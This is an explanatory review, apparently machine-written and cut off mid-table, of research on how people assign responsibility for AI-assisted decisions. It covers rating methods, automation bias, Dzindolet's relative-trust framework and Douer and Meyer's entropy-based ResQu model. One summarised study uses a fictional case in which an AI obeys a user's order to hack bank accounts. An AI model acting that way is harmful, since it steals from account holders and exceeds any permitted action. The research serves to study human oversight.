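# Who is held responsible for AI-assisted decisions: the person, the system and the effect of trust

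## What responsibility means here and how it is measured

Responsibility for an AI-assisted decision means who answers for the outcome when a person decides with help from a machine. The machine is an automated decision aid ("the aid"), which can be anything from a simple alarm to an AI model, as long as it advises a person who makes or approves the decision. If the decision turns out badly, people can blame that person, the aid, or those who built and deployed it, and they can credit the same parties for a good decision. Psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all studied how people divide blame and credit, and they have used "responsibility" to mean several different things.

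Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan application, a loan officer approves the recommendation, and the bank sends the letter. Months later an audit finds that the applicant met every lending criterion and was wrongly refused. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the officer insists that she followed the workflow and the vendor replies that the model only recommended outcomes. Both may be right, but the bank still has to decide who is responsible and for what.

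### Kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility is how much a party contributed to the outcome. The officer has some because her approval released the letter. The aid has some too, because a different recommendation would probably have led to a different letter. Moral responsibility adds a judgment about whether the party deserves blame for a bad outcome or praise for a good one.

People distinguish between causing harm and being to blame for it when researchers ask about each. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a fictional case in which a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system obeys. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 62 as a cause of the losses and 47 for blame, and the user 82 as a cause and 87 for blame. Credit and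 blame can also differ, as Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, where active AI assistants received more credit than blame.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone else. Even if the officer did nothing wrong, she may owe the applicant an explanation. Legal liability is the obligation under law to make good the harm, and it can arise without moral fault. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for what another has done, so the bank might have to compensate the applicant even if nobody there deserves blame.

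*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) divides responsibility more finely, into eight notions, each with its own statements, such as that the agent "should justify their advice" or "has the authority to prevent further offenses". The paper reports two surveys of 200 people each on bail decisions, using real defendants' records from Florida. AI and human agents were advisers in one survey and decision-makers in the other. Participants assigned more of the tasks, authority and obligations to human agents, but similar amounts of causal responsibility, blame and liability to both. They also expected both to justify themselves. A survey that asked only "how responsible is the AI?" would have combined these separate judgments into one answer.

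Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. One is control: the person acted freely and what she did made a difference to the outcome. The other is knowledge: she understood what she was doing well enough to see what might follow. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put the first condition in causal terms, as having caused or contributed to the harm, whereas Lima and colleagues stress freedom from coercion. The difference matters at the edges, since a person acting under threat causes harm without being free. If the bank lets the officer overrule the aid and shows her the whole file, she meets both conditions. If the software hides the income figures behind the recommendation, her knowledge is poor and the case for blaming her weakens, though her click released the letter just the same. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine could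 ever meet these conditions.)

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that the aid will help a person reach their goal under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid or leaving the decision to it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. The officer may trust the model but still decide from her own calculations because the bank's rules require it. Or she may think the model is mediocre but follow it because she has two hundred files to clear by five o'clock.

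In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants almost always relied on an AI system when it left them a single action, but this reveals little about whether they trusted it. Participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone, and in each emergency the system greyed out some of the six possible actions. Those with a single action left could take it or reject everything, and they rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. Because they had almost no alternative, the researchers had to ask whether they trusted the system, with items such as "I can trust the system."

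Some researchers infer trust from behaviour instead. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), participants judged whether factory items were intact or defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed a classifier's verdict. Douer and Meyer measured how much each participant's threshold for calling an item defective shifted when the light changed, and took a larger shift as a sign of greater trust. Participants who were poor at the task shifted too little when they had a good classifier. Their combined sensitivity, a measure of how well they told defective items from intact ones, was 2.0, while the classifier alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to obey the light. Failing to rely on an aid when one should is called disuse, and relying on it when one should not is called misuse. The threshold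 shifts don't show why these participants relied too little on the light. They may have distrusted it or wanted to do the job themselves.

Measuring reliance is also different from measuring responsibility, because an officer can follow the aid every time and still feel wholly responsible for each letter. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested the common hope that people who know they are responsible will check the machine. Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. A warning about possible system errors made them verify more, but a reminder that they were responsible for the decision did not. This comparison varied *assigned* responsibility and measured checking, so it does not show how responsible the participants felt.

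### Separate ratings and fixed totals

Two quantities recur in this research. Felt responsibility is how responsible users of an AI aid say they are for the outcome. Attribution to the system is how responsible the user or an observer judges the aid itself to be. Researchers measure these quantities in two ways, and the choice of method can change the apparent result.

One way to measure responsibility is to have participants rate each party separately. Faas and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with matching statements about the system and its developer. A participant could agree fully with all three. Carro and Lagnado also used separate scales. In their first experiment, where the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 80 as a cause and the user 42. These scores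 can add up to more than 100 because they are not shares of a total.

The other way to measure responsibility is to have participants divide a fixed total between the parties. Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 with the person at one end and the partner at the other, so assigning more responsibility to one meant assigning less to the other.

Suppose the bank replaces a simple credit score with an AI model that also gives a written explanation, and people rate responsibility for the same wrongful refusal with each aid. In this invented example, they rate the officer at 70 both times, but the credit score at 20 and the AI model at 50. They then divide 100 points between the officer and the aid in proportion to those ratings.

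| Aid in use | Officer, separate scale | Aid, separate scale | Officer's share of 100 | Aid's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 70 | 20 | 78 | 22 |
| AI model | 70 | 50 | 58 | 42 |

The officer's share drops by 20 points although people hold her just as responsible as before. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that people blame her less because of the new model. Shares can also hide a real change. If people came to blame the bank's management and halved their ratings of both the officer and the aid, the two shares would stay the same.

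The same arithmetic affects research on groups. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) cites a 2002 experiment by Forsyth and colleagues in which members of groups of two to eight divided 100 responsibility points among themselves. Members of larger groups took fewer points each. Some of that drop is surely psychological, but an even split alone would lower each person's share from 50 points in a pair to 12.5 in a group of eight.

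Separate scales avoid this problem. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, ratings of the user fell and ratings of the AI hardly moved. Under a fixed total, any points for the developer would have had to come from the user or the AI, so a fall in the user's share would have been little evidence that participants held the user less responsible. The weakness of separate scales is that a participant can give everyone 90 without showing who they think is most responsible. Fixed totals suit questions about dividing something up, such as how a court should split fault between several parties.

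### Compared with what

To interpret a finding that AI makes people feel more or less responsible, one needs to know what the researchers compared AI assistance with. The alternative may be deciding alone, with a human partner, or with a different aid.

Kirchkamp and Strobel included two of these. Their participants, mostly students in Jena, chose between an equal split of real money and an unequal one that favoured themselves. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that reproduced the choices of earlier human players. With a partner, the unequal split went through only if both chose it, so the computer was a co-decider and not just an adviser. Participants with a human partner rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who decided alone. There was no clear difference between having a human partner and having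 a computer partner. The estimates imply that people with a computer partner also felt less responsible than people deciding alone, though Kirchkamp and Strobel did not test that comparison directly.

The result was different when participants rated their responsibility for another person's payment. In the computer version, the computer chose in place of a second person, who had no say but still received a co-decider's payment. Participants felt 18.7 points more responsible for this person's payment than for that of a human co-decider who made a choice.

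Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human colleague and had no condition in which people decided alone. In their first study, participants imagined that an audit had blamed their lending team for discrimination. On average, they assigned themselves more of the 100 responsibility points when the partner was an AI (48) than when it was a colleague (41), but they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

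In another invented example, the loan officer rates her own responsibility at 90 when she decides alone, 65 with the aid and 50 with a human colleague. A researcher could correctly report that AI weakens her sense of responsibility compared with deciding alone, or that AI strengthens it compared with deciding with a colleague. A measure that divides a fixed 100 points between her and any partner could not show the first effect as a change in feeling, because she would hold all 100 points by default when she decides alone.

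### Who judges, and whether anyone really decided

An observer is someone who judges responsibility without having made the decision. Users have a motive to protect themselves that observers lack, and the difference appears even when people only imagine making the decision. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, some participants imagined themselves on the lending team and others read about an employee called Jo. When the partner was an AI, participants gave Jo 64 points on average, while those who imagined themselves in the role gave themselves 56. When the partner was human, the figures were 55 and 45. The effect of having an AI partner was about the same size from both viewpoints, but none of the participants had actually refused anyone a loan, and a real loan officer whose job was at risk might defend herself more strongly.

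Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had 633 American observers judge the real decisions of people who had divided money between themselves and a charity after advice from an AI, advice from a human, or no advice. Observers could spend up to 20 points of their own to cut a decider's earnings. On average, they spent 5.4 points to punish selfish deciders who had received no advice and 4.3 to punish those who had followed selfish advice, whether it came from an AI or a human. Yet on a responsibility slider, the same observers held selfish deciders more responsible when they had followed an AI. In this study, therefore, neither punishment nor responsibility ratings could substitute for the other.

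Many of the studies use imagined scenarios, which are cheap and easy to control. The drone experiment falls between these and decisions with real consequences, since participants made the choices themselves and learned of a crash, but no drone was at risk. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, tested directly whether real consequences matter. The 4,843 participants, from the United States and Germany, could choose between two charitable donations themselves or delegate the choice. When the donation was hypothetical, 25.9% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, as did 20.7% of those who could delegate to another person. When the experimenters paid out some of the donations, delegation to the AI rose to 29.7% and delegation to a person fell to 15.9%.

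Those percentages measure reliance, which changed in opposite directions for the two kinds of partner when the stakes were real. Hüholt also measured felt responsibility, but the wording of the question had to differ between conditions. Participants with a real donation at stake said how responsible they felt, while the others said how responsible they *would* feel. Every imagined scenario has this limit as a measure of felt responsibility, because participants are predicting a feeling they have not yet had a reason to feel.

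## Dzindolet's account: trust in the aid compared with trust in oneself

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) is an early attempt to explain why people follow machines or refuse to. It treats a weakened sense of responsibility as one of several causes of reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory. The army was then giving automated aids to its decision makers because it assumed that a person and a computer would do better together than either alone.

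Dzindolet and colleagues begin with a case where the assumption failed. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigational beacon into the flight computer. The first beacon on the computer's list of matches was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind the plane, and the crew selected it out of habit. The plane began to turn towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain.

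In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed three reasons why people rely too heavily on such systems. People take mental shortcuts, and accepting a ready-made answer is an easy one. They may also see the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. And they may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, as people often do when they work in a group, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

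Dzindolet and colleagues noticed that the same kinds of cognitive, social and motivational processes help to explain why groups of people often produce less than they could. They therefore treated a person with an aid as a team with one non-human member, and drew on research on human teams where research on machines was lacking.

The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues predicts reliance on an aid roughly as follows. People estimate how reliable the aid is and how reliable they are themselves at the same task. Comparing the two gives relative trust, also called the "perceived utility" of the aid. When it is high, people rely on the aid because it seems the better judge. They also feel dispensable, so they make less effort and leave more of the work to the aid. Mental shortcuts further increase reliance when the aid gives its answer before the person has thought about the problem.

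### When the aid answers first

Mosier and Skitka coined the term automation bias for using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Skitka put it more simply in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000): "People like to take short cuts." In extreme cases a person adopts the aid's answer at once, and in milder cases they give it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots given a poor route by a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots given no route.

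To study this, they showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. The published version, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, reports 91 students and 226 slides. About half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage. After each slide, a "contrast detector" displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then said whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were. Some students worked without the detector, and the others had one that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

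Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a student erred when the detector was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a student erred when it was right. Misuse (.27) was more common than disuse (.13), and this held at every level of accuracy. They concluded that people who see the machine's answer first tend to over-rely on it.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a good aid is rarely wrong. If both rates held for a detector that was right on 180 of 200 slides, a student would make about 5 errors on the 20 slides where the detector was wrong and about 23 on the slides where it was right. The total would be 28 or 29 errors, compared with 20 if the student had always followed the detector. This calculation is approximate because it treats the rates as simple frequencies, while Dzindolet and colleagues derived them from signal detection theory. By this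 count, most of the errors came from ignoring good advice. Some of the errors counted as misuse may also have had nothing to do with the detector, since a well-hidden soldier can fool both a person and a machine.

Bartlett and McCarley later applied a stricter standard in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. They gave people aids that were right 93% of the time and compared their performance with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their verdicts. They started from the premise that people with such aids often do worse than an ideal combination of person and aid would. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research that suggests a likely reason, which is that people move their threshold in the direction of the aid's verdict, but not far enough. Douer and Meyer saw the same thing in participants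 who judged factory items with the help of a red or green light. People can therefore be misled by an aid's mistakes and still benefit less from the aid overall than they could.

### Comparing the aid with oneself

The authority explanation is about trust. Earlier researchers had mostly asked how reliable people thought the machine was, and some had defined trust as that estimate. Dzindolet and colleagues argued that an estimate of reliability means little without something to compare it with. They found a standard of comparison in experiments by Lee and Moray from the early 1990s, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Each of the plant's three subsystems could run manually or automatically, and one of them failed from time to time. How much participants used the automation depended on how able they thought it was compared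 with themselves.

Suppose a loan officer believes she judges 90 out of 100 files correctly. Dzindolet's account predicts that if the bank improves its model from 70 correct files to 85, she will rely on it no more than before, because she still thinks she is better. A further improvement to 95 should lead her to rely on it more, provided she notices the improvement.

Dzindolet and colleagues used this threshold to explain why some experimenters had found that people rely more on more reliable machines while others had found no difference. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system did the monitoring. They over-relied on it about equally whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. Participants whose system alternated between the two rates did not over-rely, perhaps because the changes kept them suspicious.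 The threshold can explain the similar over-reliance at the two constant rates, but only after the fact. Dzindolet and colleagues give no ratings of how good these participants thought they were, so the same explanation would have fitted the opposite result.

People can also misjudge either side of the comparison. They tend to overestimate themselves, for example by exaggerating their share of a group's work or expecting to finish more tasks in a given time than they do. They also have what Dzindolet and colleagues call a bias toward automation. Before the slides began, the researchers told half of one group of students that they would see the contrast detector's decisions, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. They told everyone that the aid was not perfect. On average, students expected the detector to make 14.19 errors in 200 slides and the previous participant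 to make 46.17. Someone guessing at random would make about 100.

The two biases lead to opposite errors, with too much faith in the machine causing misuse and too much faith in oneself causing disuse. The framework can therefore explain either error, but nobody can predict which one a person will make without measuring both kinds of trust.

Drzakowski (2005) measured trust in the aid and trust in oneself, or something close to them. In a simulated airport security check, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener predicted how much they used it. Self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with trust. If the students had been weighing the screener against themselves, the more confident ones should have used it less. The result is therefore evidence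 against the new part of Dzindolet's account, the comparison with trust in oneself. However, a null result from one sample can't settle the matter, and a self-efficacy scale is not the same as an estimate of one's own error rate.

### Choosing oneself over a better aid

In a second set of experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues removed the shortcut. Students saw each slide, gave their answer and rated their confidence, and only then saw the detector's answer. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. They would receive 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten slides picked at random.

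Most students chose their own decisions over the detector's, including 81% of those who knew that the detector had done far better. In a related experiment by Moes and others, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Dzindolet and colleagues read the contrast with the earlier experiment as indirect evidence of automation bias. On their reading, people misuse the machine's answer when they see it first and disuse it when it comes afterwards. But the students' task also differed. In the earlier experiment, they gave a verdict on every slide and could combine their own impression with the detector's. In the later ones, they made a single choice between two complete sets of answers, with a small reward attached. People might take some advice on individual slides and still not want to hand over the whole job.

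The students also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% of those who chose themselves over the aid wrote that they trusted it less than themselves, as relative trust would predict. Among students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, 71% wrote that they would earn no more by relying on it. That was true, but it gave them no reason to prefer themselves, and Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that these students wanted to feel in control.

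Other students felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for his or her own performance seemed "more 'fair'", and another that rewards should depend on how well one had done. Of the students with a human aid, 24 (43.64%) gave a reason of this kind, compared with 9 (16.67%) of those with an automated aid. These reasons are the closest the soldier experiments come to responsibility, but they concern credit, or whether a person deserves a reward that someone else's work has earned. That could explain the difference between the two aids, since students may have felt that taking coupons for another student's answers meant taking something from that student, a concern that would not arise with a contrast detector. We can't tell from these figures whether the same students would have felt more to blame for following bad advice from a human than from a machine.

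Members of the same group later revised the account to allow for such choices. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguished between people who do not realise they have a choice, people who misjudge which option is better, and people who knowingly pick the worse one. Relative trust can explain only the decisions of the second group.

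Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, then tested whether personal investment leads people to knowingly pick the worse option. Some participants could rely on their own performance or on a machine, and the others on another person's performance or on the machine. The researchers told them how many errors the person and the machine had made, so they knew which was more accurate. Participants whose own performance was at issue were more likely to refuse a better machine and less likely to accept a worse one. Beck and colleagues call this a John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

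### After the aid makes a mistake

High expectations of a machine make its errors more damaging to trust. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared reliance on human and automated aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students expressed a more favourable view of the automated aids but were more likely to disuse them than the human ones. To explain this, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an assumption that machines work without fault. We know that people make mistakes, and we make allowances for them. When a machine misses an obvious target, it violates the assumption, and trust in it can then fall below trust in a person who has made the same mistake.

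In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report three studies with the Fort Sill slides and find that an explanation could prevent this collapse. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who had the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

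This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that explaining why a machine fails will help people recognise when to doubt it. Here the explanation seems to have made errors in general look excusable, which is useful when the aid is good and harmful when it is bad. The 2003 studies measured trust and reliance, so they do not show whether people also hold the aid less responsible for an excusable error, or blame the person who followed it less.

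### More trust in people than in machines

The bias toward automation has not been well supported as a general rule. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested it with loan decisions. The 281 participants assessed ten fictional applicants and made the final decision themselves after seeing a recommendation from an AI, a conventional decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The researchers described each of these sources as more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, one recommendation was plainly wrong because it proposed a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts.

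Participants then rated their trust in the support from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether it "took responsibility for its actions". This second rating measures how much responsibility participants attributed to the support, not how responsible they felt themselves. Rieger and colleagues repeated the procedure with simulated X-ray images and with containers at an imaginary chemical plant.

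| Task | Trust: colleague | Trust: AI | Trust: support system | Responsibility: colleague | Responsibility: AI | Responsibility: support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 | 5.08 | 3.66 | 3.40 |
| X-ray images | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 | 5.07 | 2.68 | 2.99 |
| Chemical plant | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 | 4.42 | 2.81 | 2.80 |

The colleague did better on both measures in all three tasks. Participants also did not forgive the colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's, although the perfect automation schema implies that they should. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results point to an "imperfect automation schema" instead.

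Much of the conflict with the earlier findings probably comes from who the human was. Dzindolet's students compared a machine with the previous participant, another student who saw slides for less than a second, while Rieger's participants had an expert. Someone could expect fewer errors from a computer than from a random student and still prefer an experienced banker to both. The timing also differs. The 14.19 and 46.17 were expectations before any work began, whereas Rieger and colleagues asked about trust after ten decisions. The stakes may matter too. Pearson (2016) gave 126 participants conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool about the safest route for a military convoy, and trust in the person rose with the perceived risk.

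Rieger and colleagues' sample may also understate trust in all three kinds of support. They excluded participants who had followed the plainly wrong recommendation exactly, 19 of them in the loan experiment, because they could not tell whether these participants were inattentive or too trusting. The precaution was reasonable, but it may have removed the people who trusted their adviser most.

The loan experiment raises a further difficulty for the 2001 framework, which treats trust in the aid and its perceived reliability as the same thing. Participants trusted the colleague more than either machine, but they rated all three about equally reliable and followed their advice about equally closely. When people say they trust a colleague, they must therefore partly mean something other than that they expect few errors, and that part of trust did not affect how participants used the advice.

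### Feeling dispensable

In the framework, relative trust also reduces effort. For this idea, Dzindolet and colleagues drew on research into social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, and particularly on James Shepperd's expectancy-value theory. According to Shepperd, people work harder when they think their effort is needed, that success will bring a good result, and that the result is worth the effort.

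The aid affects whether people think their own effort is needed, which Shepperd calls "expectancy". In a 1982 experiment, Harkins and Petty had people list uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. When the object was a knife, which was easy, group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone. They did not when it was a detached doorknob, presumably because the task was hard enough for everyone's ideas to seem necessary. By the same logic, a loan officer who thinks the model is better than she is will see little point in reading the file herself.

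"Instrumentality" is the belief that the team's success will lead to something good. Shepperd told some participants that their group had a 7 in 10 chance of a reward for producing many ideas. Others had an actual chance of 1 in 200, and they did worse, even though they guessed their chance was about 1 in 4. In the bank, an officer who believes head office will overrule her branch anyway has little reason to get the file right.

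The last factor, outcome value, is the importance of the result minus the burden of working for it. Fatigue, boredom and a heavy workload increase the burden, while rewards and penalties increase the importance. An officer at the end of a long day might approve the recommendation without checking it, even though she knows that her check is needed and would help the applicant.

Dzindolet and colleagues give all this the heading "diffusion of responsibility", but their account does not include felt responsibility as a step between relative trust and reliance. Their only claim about responsibility itself is that the human "may feel less responsible" with an automated system, which they infer from the idea that a person and a computer form a team. They report no ratings of effort or felt responsibility from the soldier experiments.

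People in groups loaf partly because nobody can tell who did what. Dzindolet and colleagues set that cause aside because a person working with a computer can usually be identified and evaluated. This seems right, but it removes one of the main reasons to expect people to loaf with a machine as they do with one another.

### Evidence on responsibility itself

A direct measure existed at the time. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated missions, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

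The monitor helped overall, with 88.67 correct responses over the 100 events against 83.68 without it. But it stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. These errors measure reliance, and they fit relative trust poorly. Students relied on the monitor to detect events even though they thought it announced only about 81% of them (it actually announced 94%). Automation bias fits better, because it doesn't require people to think highly of the machine.

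Skitka also asked the students with the monitor how far they agreed that it "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map. Those who agreed more strongly missed more of the silent events (a correlation of .44 among 39 students) and followed more of the wrong instructions (.66). The 2001 framework only assumes this link between responsibility and reliance.

The test has weaknesses, though. The students answered after the flights, so those who had left the work to the monitor may have been describing what they had done. Students who believed that the monitor made them more accurate also made more errors (correlations of .44 and .59), and simple correlations cannot separate the effect of trust from that of off-loading. The question was about who had the job of watching the gauges, not who is to blame when something goes wrong. Students with and without the monitor said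 that they had tried equally hard, which goes against the framework's account of effort.

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped to watch the instruments. The pairs' error rates did not differ significantly from those of students working alone. Sharing the task could have made the pairs less vigilant by diluting responsibility, while having a second observer could have made them more vigilant. These effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have been strong.

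A study of professional pilots suggests that a person's own sense of responsibility may matter more than the responsibility others assign. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulation, but this had no significant effect. Similarly, reminding Kupfer and colleagues' participants of their responsibility did not make them check their dashboard. The pilots' own sense of accountability did matter, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and pilots who feel accountable may differ from others in many ways.

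More recent studies that measure how responsible people feel support part of the analogy with human groups. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that input from an AI weakened users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. Kirchkamp and Strobel found similar ratings with computer and human partners, as one would expect if a machine counts as a member of the group. But Nyilasy and colleagues' results with imagined lending teams suggest that responsibility may shift less easily to a machine than to a person.

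## How much of the decision the person really made

To judge whether people feel too much or too little responsibility for an aided decision, we need to estimate how much of the decision was theirs. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to calculate this. Their model covers only causal responsibility, and they demonstrated it on autonomous weapons. Governments had promised to keep a human involved whenever such weapons use lethal force, but Douer and Meyer doubted that a human's presence ensures any real influence on the result.

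Suppose a colleague who cannot see the files tries to guess the loan officer's decisions from the AI model's recommendations. ResQu turns the colleague's remaining uncertainty into a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0 if the colleague guesses right every time, because the officer has then added nothing of her own, and 1 if the recommendations are no help in guessing, because the decisions are then entirely hers.

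### Entropy and the person's share

The model measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. That is 0 bits for a certain event, 1 bit for heads on a fair coin, and about 3.3 bits for something with a 1 in 10 chance. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible events:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

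A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32), because its tosses are easier to guess.

Now let X be the person's choice and Y the aid's output. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the choice that remains once one knows the output. The person's share is this remainder divided by the original uncertainty:

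share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal for half the files, and the officer is equally likely to follow it whether it recommends refusal or approval. She then refuses half the applicants, so the entropy of her decision, H(X), is 1 bit, and her share of the decision depends only on how often she follows the model.

| Recommendations the officer follows | Her share |
|---|---|
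| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

When she agrees with the model in 90 files out of 100, her share is still 0.47, because someone who saw only the recommendations could not tell which 10 files she would decide differently. The share is therefore not the proportion of decisions she made herself.

The 2018 paper writes the numerator in an equivalent form, H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the output together. Several later papers by Douer and Meyer mistakenly print H(X,Y) − H(X), which measures how uncertain the aid's output is once the person's choice is known. The error makes no difference in the loan example, where H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Douer and Meyer evidently used the correct form in their calculations. They predict a share of 73% for one of their experimental conditions,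 and the published settings give that figure with the correct formula but about 48% with the misprinted one.

### The best level of reliance

Trust is not in the formula and affects the share only through reliance. An officer who distrusts the model but follows it because the bank insists therefore has the same small share as one who follows it because they trust it.

Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory to work out how far a person *should* rely on an aid. The theory describes how well a judge can tell two overlapping categories apart. In their experiments, the judge is a factory inspector, and defective items tend to be longer than intact ones. The inspector's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average lengths of the two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an inspector with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2.3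 is right 87% of the time.

The inspector also needs a threshold for rejecting an item, and the best one depends on how common defects are and what each mistake costs:

β = (1 − P)/P × (value of a correct acceptance − value of a wrong rejection)/(value of a correct rejection − value of a wrong acceptance)

Here P is the probability of a defect, and β is how many times more likely the observed length must be for a defective item than for an intact one before rejection is the better choice. In the experiments, 40% of the items were defective. Participants gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. With these values, β is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

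A red light from an aid with a d′ of 2.3 raises P, the probability of a defect, from 40% to 82% and lowers β to about 0.14. The inspector should then reject the item unless its length is at least about seven times as likely for an intact item as for a defective one. An inspector with a d′ of 1 will rarely see a length that clear, and by this calculation should follow the light about 98% of the time, which leaves the inspector a share of only 12%.

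The person's best share of the decision generally falls as the aid improves and rises as the person improves. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20% once the aid's d′ is more than double the person's. If their d′ values are equal, the best share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor aid is of little use even to a poor judge.

On Dzindolet's account of relative trust, a loan officer ignores an improvement in the model if she still thinks she is better than it is. According to ResQu, she should rely on the improved model more, even if she really is better, because two imperfect judgments based on different information can correct each other.

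"Different information" is an important condition. Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the aid observe unrelated properties, such as a target's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. A loan officer and an AI model that read the same credit file don't meet this condition. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, to someone who has their own information, an aid's output can be worth anything from almost nothing to many times its stand-alone value. It is worth almost nothing if it repeats what the person knows. But if the model's recommendation is reversed for some files and only the officer can see which, the recommendations could be nearly useless alone and very informative to her. One can still calculate her actual share in such cases, but the predictions about her best share may not hold.

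### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments with the factory items and the red or green light. In the first, 60 students in Tel Aviv judged rectangles whose lengths overlapped either heavily (a d′ of 1, the "less able" participants) or slightly (2.3, the "more able" ones). Everyone judged 100 items with a weak aid (a d′ of 1) and 100 with a good aid (2.3), and the first 50 with each aid were mainly practice. In the second experiment, 30 "less able" students used two good aids. One was set to weigh the possible mistakes the same way as the participants' payoffs. The other was set so strongly towards catching defects that it showed red for about 80% of the items.

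Douer and Meyer compared three kinds of responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is the share of the decision a person would contribute if they used the aid perfectly. Measured responsibility is the share calculated from participants' actual choices. Subjective responsibility is how participants rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7, and it comes closest to felt responsibility.

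| Participants | Aid | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
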